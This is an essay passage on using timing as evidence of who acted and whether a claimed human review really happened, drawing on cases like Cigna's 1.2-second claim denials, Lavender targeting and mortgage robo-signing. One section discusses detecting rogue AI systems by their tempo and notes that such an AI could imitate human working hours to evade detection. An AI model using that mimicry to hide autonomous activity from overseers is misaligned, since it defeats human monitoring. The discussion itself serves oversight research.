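One small experiment did have known labels, although it tested people's judgement instead of a formula. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) had either a person or an AI system control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with the same body, face and voice in both cases. Fifty online participants watched eight clips of about 5 to 40 seconds and rated each from −10 (AI) to 10 (human).

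The average ratings for the two kinds of control differed by only 0.34 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.67. The researchers had treated any difference within 2 points as practically equivalent, and the whole interval fell within that range. Participants could barely tell the two apart, although they said they had relied partly on pacing, response times and the regularity of the robot's movements. They tended to take rigid timing as a sign of AI, much as Li did on Moltbook.

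With so few clips, the result could depend heavily on the particular scenes. The participants also couldn't talk to the robot or watch it for an hour, and timing software might detect differences that people miss. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust a customer's feeling, based on an agent's pauses, that it "seems human".

### Tempo as a sign of autonomy

Some researchers want to use rhythm for the reverse purpose, to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose looking at a system's tempo, decisions and outputs. An autonomous system might carry out thousands of tasks in milliseconds or work without a break. One of their examples is a 56-hour burst of code changes on GitHub. An AI system under human direction should alternate between fast work and pauses while the person reviews the results and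 decides on the next command.

The three experts interviewed about this proposal all doubted that tempo would be reliable. A cybersecurity professional described timing as a long-running arms race between attackers and defenders, and a threat-modelling researcher expected a rogue AI to imitate human working hours. An AI safety researcher thought an agent's tempo might not differ from a human's, even without deception. An agent with plenty of time could divide a large job into ordinary steps and work through them at an ordinary pace.

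Bollinger and colleagues therefore rate tempo as the least reliable of the three signs, useful mainly against unsophisticated systems. They give the most weight to outputs, especially work far more thorough than the task required. This ranking is based on the same three interviews, because Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed rogue AI attack to test it against.

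## Can timing show that a claimed human review took place?

When an operator promises human review, a wholesaler may worry that no person is involved, which is the opposite of the worry about a hidden controller. Suppose the catering firm in Leeds says that its finance manager reads every supply contract before the buying agent accepts it. The wholesaler sends a 2,000-word contract and receives approval 20 seconds later.

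At 238 words a minute, the average adult reading speed, the contract takes

2,000 / 238 × 60 ≈ 504 seconds

to read. The approval took about 4% of that. To get through the whole text in 20 seconds, the manager would have had to read 6,000 words a minute, more than seven times the laboratory record. So the manager did not read the contract between its arrival and its approval.

The wholesaler would learn much less from an approval after 20 minutes. The manager might have read every clause twice, or gone to lunch and clicked "approve" afterward. As in distance bounding, only a short time is strong evidence. An approval that comes too quickly can refute a claim of careful reading, but a long delay can't confirm it.

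Twenty seconds may be too short for a manager to read a contract, but it does not rule out every kind of review. The manager may have read a draft the day before. The agent may have supplied a summary, and 20 seconds is enough to read about 79 words at average speed. If the contract is a standard form, perhaps only the price was new. The manager's job may also be to answer one small question, such as whether the total is under £5,000. Much therefore depends on what the firm promised, since "a person approves every order" could be true at 20 seconds an order.

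Many approvals in a day are harder to explain away than a single quick one, because reading the contracts earlier would still have taken time. If the manager approves 150 contracts of this length in a day, reading them all would take 21 hours. The wholesaler would need to know how many contracts the manager handles in total. Outsiders rarely know this, but employers, auditors and courts can often find out.

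### Thresholds from exams and surveys

Testing researchers have used response time to measure effort for decades. In low-stakes exams, some students click through the questions without reading them. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response time effort, the share of questions on which a student takes longer than a threshold. One common rule, from Wise and Lingling Ma, sets the threshold at 10% of the average time for the question, with a maximum of 10 seconds. If students take 60 seconds on average, an answer in under 6 seconds counts as a rapid guess.

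Examiners can check such a threshold because each question has a right answer. If the fast responses are guesses, they should be right about as often as chance predicts, which is a quarter of the time with four options. Most human reviews can't be checked this way. The measure also misses a student who waits 40 seconds and then guesses.

Survey researchers look for "speeders" in a similar way. In a 2014 study, Chan Zhang and Frederick Conrad used a threshold of 300 milliseconds per word and found that people who answered faster than this were also more likely to give the same answer to every item in a list, which suggests that the threshold detects some careless answering. But 300 milliseconds per word is 200 words a minute, which is slower than the average adult reads. For a 20-word question, the threshold is 6 seconds. Someone who reads 300 words a minute, the top of the usual range, could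 read the question in 4 seconds, answer honestly in one more, and still be flagged as careless.

A time threshold for reviewers can support an accusation only if it is much lower than the average time, and 20 seconds for 2,000 words is low enough.

### Cigna and 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for a suspiciously fast review comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which checks each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses Cigna will pay to have it used for. The system sends mismatches to a company doctor, who signs the refusals in batches.

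ProPublica attributes the 1.2 seconds to internal documents but doesn't explain the calculation. One former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds each. Some claims could easily have received real attention even if the average was that short.

The volume of refusals is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on either figure. According to a company spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, one medical director handled 121,000 PxDx cases in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said these were refusals. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they could have spent an average of at most 9.5 seconds on each case. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and form a medical judgement in that time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said PxDx refusals are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything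 like that".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July 2023 statement, it described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. It has also said that review happens only after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Whether PxDx is called AI makes little difference to the timing, because a simple list can determine the outcome of a claim as completely as a neural network can.

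Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plans did not allow an algorithm to make this decision even if a medical director "pushes the button". It added that the doctors, at 1.2 seconds a request, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

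The patients allege that the reviews took 1.2 seconds, but the court has not made that finding. At that stage, a judge has to take the patients' account as true. The court also rejected part of the case on evidence unrelated to speed. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a distinctive letter, and that three of the six patients had no such letter. The patients offered nothing to contradict this, so the court ruled that PxDx had not been used on those three claims. A filing from August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, describes a case still in its evidence-gathering stage. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

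### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. The article relied on testimony from six intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University's summary. One said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target". According to an extract on Longreads, that time was for making sure the target was male. The same officer, identified as B. by Common Dreams, also spoke of "just a few seconds".

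Both figures are one unnamed officer's recollection and not measurements from a log. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the accounts.

If the recollection is accurate, the officer could have checked in 20 seconds whether a target was a man, but could not have carefully studied the intelligence behind the name, which the army reportedly did not require. According to Fortune's summary of the article, Israeli intelligence knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate, and its list at one point had as many as 37,000 people on it. If one name in ten was wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and confirming that the target was male would catch only the women among them.

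The Israeli military replied that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military also rejected "outright" the claim that the tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The military's first reply and the officer's account could both be true, because the reply describes a rule and the officer described a practice. To find out whether analysts followed the rule, an investigator would need records of what they opened before each strike and how often they rejected a name.

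### Robo-signing

US mortgage companies faced a similar scandal in 2010, with no AI involved. To repossess a home, they often had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. The Congressional Research Service describes "robo-signing" as having a few people sign very large numbers of these documents.

The evidence on time comes from the signers' own testimony. In *The Deposition of Erica A. Johnson-Seck* (2009), Johnson-Seck, a vice president of OneWest Bank, said each document took "not more than 30 seconds" because the signature had shrunk to a single letter E. Johnson-Seck also agreed that about 750 documents a week was a reasonable estimate. The lawyer had reached that figure by dividing Johnson-Seck's guess at the office's total by eight signers.

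In another answer, Johnson-Seck put the time spent signing at "ten minutes, maybe" a day. At 150 documents a day, that is 4 seconds each, whereas 30 seconds each would take an hour and a quarter. Neither answer was based on a measurement, but the exact number matters less because Johnson-Seck also admitted to not reading each document before signing it.

The quick signature fitted the job as Johnson-Seck described it, in which an outside contractor checked the documents and Johnson-Seck looked mainly at which company the signature was for. Dividing the work this way can be sensible. But in an affidavit for a Brooklyn case, Johnson-Seck had sworn to facts "from my own knowledge and from review of the documents", and the quick signature did not fit that claim.

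Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document team at the lender GMAC, signed even more. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and accepted that it might once have been 10,000. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, reported that 10,000 a month left only 1.5 minutes for each. But a month of 21 eight-hour days has 10,080 minutes, which leaves about one minute per document, and less once the time he spent managing his team of 14 is subtracted.

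A minute might be enough for the check Stephan described, comparing a few figures and the borrower's name with a computer system. It would not be enough to read the affidavit and its exhibits, and Stephan admitted not reading every paragraph or inspecting the exhibits. In September 2010, a Maine judge ruled that Stephan had acted in bad faith by signing an affidavit without reading it or appearing before a notary, Mainebiz reported. The judge ordered Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that brought the case, to pay some of the homeowner's legal fees. Maine's highest court later upheld the decision, including the refusal to hold GMAC in contempt, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*.

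The banks maintained that they had repossessed no homes wrongly. ProPublica quotes Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase: "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house." OneWest signed a consent order with its regulator without admitting or denying the conduct, according to an Intercept article excerpted by Public Citizen. The banks may have been right about many homeowners, since a borrower can be in default whether or not anyone reads the file. A decision made without a review may still be correct, but nobody has done the check that would have shown whether it was.

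### Approving an agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents similarly receive many small requests for approval. A coding agent may ask before it edits a file, runs a command or downloads a program. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. It also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

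A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve 93. A fast approval doesn't prove much either, because a request to run a familiar command may be ten words long and take under three seconds to read. But approving 2,000 lines of new code in three seconds would be evidence that the reviewer hadn't read them.

In a survey that Sonar published in January 2026, only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from a low figure, but people seldom claim to be less careful than they are.

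### Signatures, touches and screen logs

The catering firm could offer the wholesaler better records than a time of approval, though none would show that anyone thought about the contract. It might attach a digital signature made with the finance manager's key, require a security key (a small device that signs only when somebody touches it), or keep a log of what was on the manager's screen.

| Record | What it shows | What else could account for it |
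|---|---|---|
| Signed approval | Somebody or something used the manager's key | Software with access to the key, or a colleague |
| Touch on a security key | Someone touched the device | A colleague, or a manager who tapped without looking |
| Screen-activity log | The page was open and the computer was active | An empty chair, or software that produces activity |

A fingerprint or PIN ties the touch more closely to the manager, though a PIN can be shared. Lending the device to a colleague would be rental fraud. Even without a stand-in, a manager in a hurry can approve 150 contracts with a genuine fingerprint each time and not review any of them.

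The mortgage companies had an older proof of presence, the notary, whose job is to watch a person sign, but documents could appear signed and witnessed when no notary had watched. Johnson-Seck's notaries sat outside the office and couldn't see the signing. According to ProPublica, a former legal assistant at one Florida law firm testified that paralegals there notarised documents before anybody had signed them, and that a manager taught others to forge the manager's signature.

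Signed records are still useful, because they make a named person answerable. New York's courts responded to robo-signing by requiring a signed affirmation from the bank's lawyer as well. In *Onewest Bank, F.S.B. v Drayton* (2010), Judge Arthur Schack dismissed a foreclosure that relied on Johnson-Seck's affidavit, but let the bank try again if its lawyer affirmed having personally reviewed the bank's records. The form warned of disciplinary action, which gives the lawyer a reason to read the file but doesn't prove that the lawyer will.

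### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

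The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. In a separate ruling that day, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions.

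Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027.

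None of these rules sets a minimum review time. They concern the reviewer's authority, competence and information, which timing doesn't measure. Timing can still be evidence against a company, as it was in the Cigna order. California law allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request can hardly be making that decision. But a doctor who spent ten minutes on each file and had no power to overrule the system would still fail the European test.

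Most of these rules don't cover the catering firm's olive oil purchase. Article 22 covers decisions about individual people, and buying groceries is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The wholesaler would have to rely on whatever the firm promised in its contract.

### Testing the reviewer

Planted errors directly test whether a reviewer is paying attention. Some airport security software already adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans to see whether the screener notices. An auditor could occasionally give the finance manager a contract with a wrong total, and cancel the contract if the manager approves it.

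Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of such errors (an invented figure). That reviewer would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, while somebody who approves everything would always miss all five. Five misses would therefore be very strong evidence against careful review, even if the manager had waited nine minutes before each click. Catching the errors is weaker evidence that a person did the work, because the manager could have asked a model to look for mistakes. The wholesaler also can't easily run this test alone, because if it sent a contract with a wrong total, the buying agent might correct it before the manager saw it.

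Written reasons help show that a person reviewed a case if they refer to its details and someone checks them against the file. "Approved, looks fine" could go on any contract. But a language model can produce detailed reasons in seconds, so they are most useful when an auditor can ask the reviewer about them later.

Rates of refusal and reversal take longer to collect but cost little. If a careful manager would reject 1.6% of contracts, the chance of approving 200 in a row is about 4%. If almost every contract is sound, a perfect record isn't evidence either way. Appeals test the reviewer's decisions, but only in cases where people appeal. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans, patients appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals, so about 16% of all refusals were overturned. These figures come from a congressional committee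 chair's letter, reported by ProPublica, and don't cover PxDx claims. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals, so most PxDx mistakes would never reach a second reviewer.

A second reviewer can also miss mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

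All of this costs money, but real review usually costs more. Reading 100 contracts of 2,000 words each takes 14 hours, or nearly two working days for one person. Planting an error in one contract out of 50 would add about 17 minutes. Having a colleague reread 5% of the contracts, without knowing the manager's decisions, would add another 42 minutes.

Monitoring reviewers directly is more intrusive and may work less well. A firm that records the manager's screen all day collects a lot of private information and learns mainly that a page was open. If it sets a minimum of 504 seconds per contract, a manager can leave the page open for that long without reading it. Targets that encourage speed do more harm. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them no reason to slow down.

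Spot checks also have to test whether the review took place. OneWest used to verify the figures in all its affidavits of debt and cut this to 10% because it found few errors. The figures may well have been accurate, but checking them could not have shown that the person swearing to them hadn't read the document.
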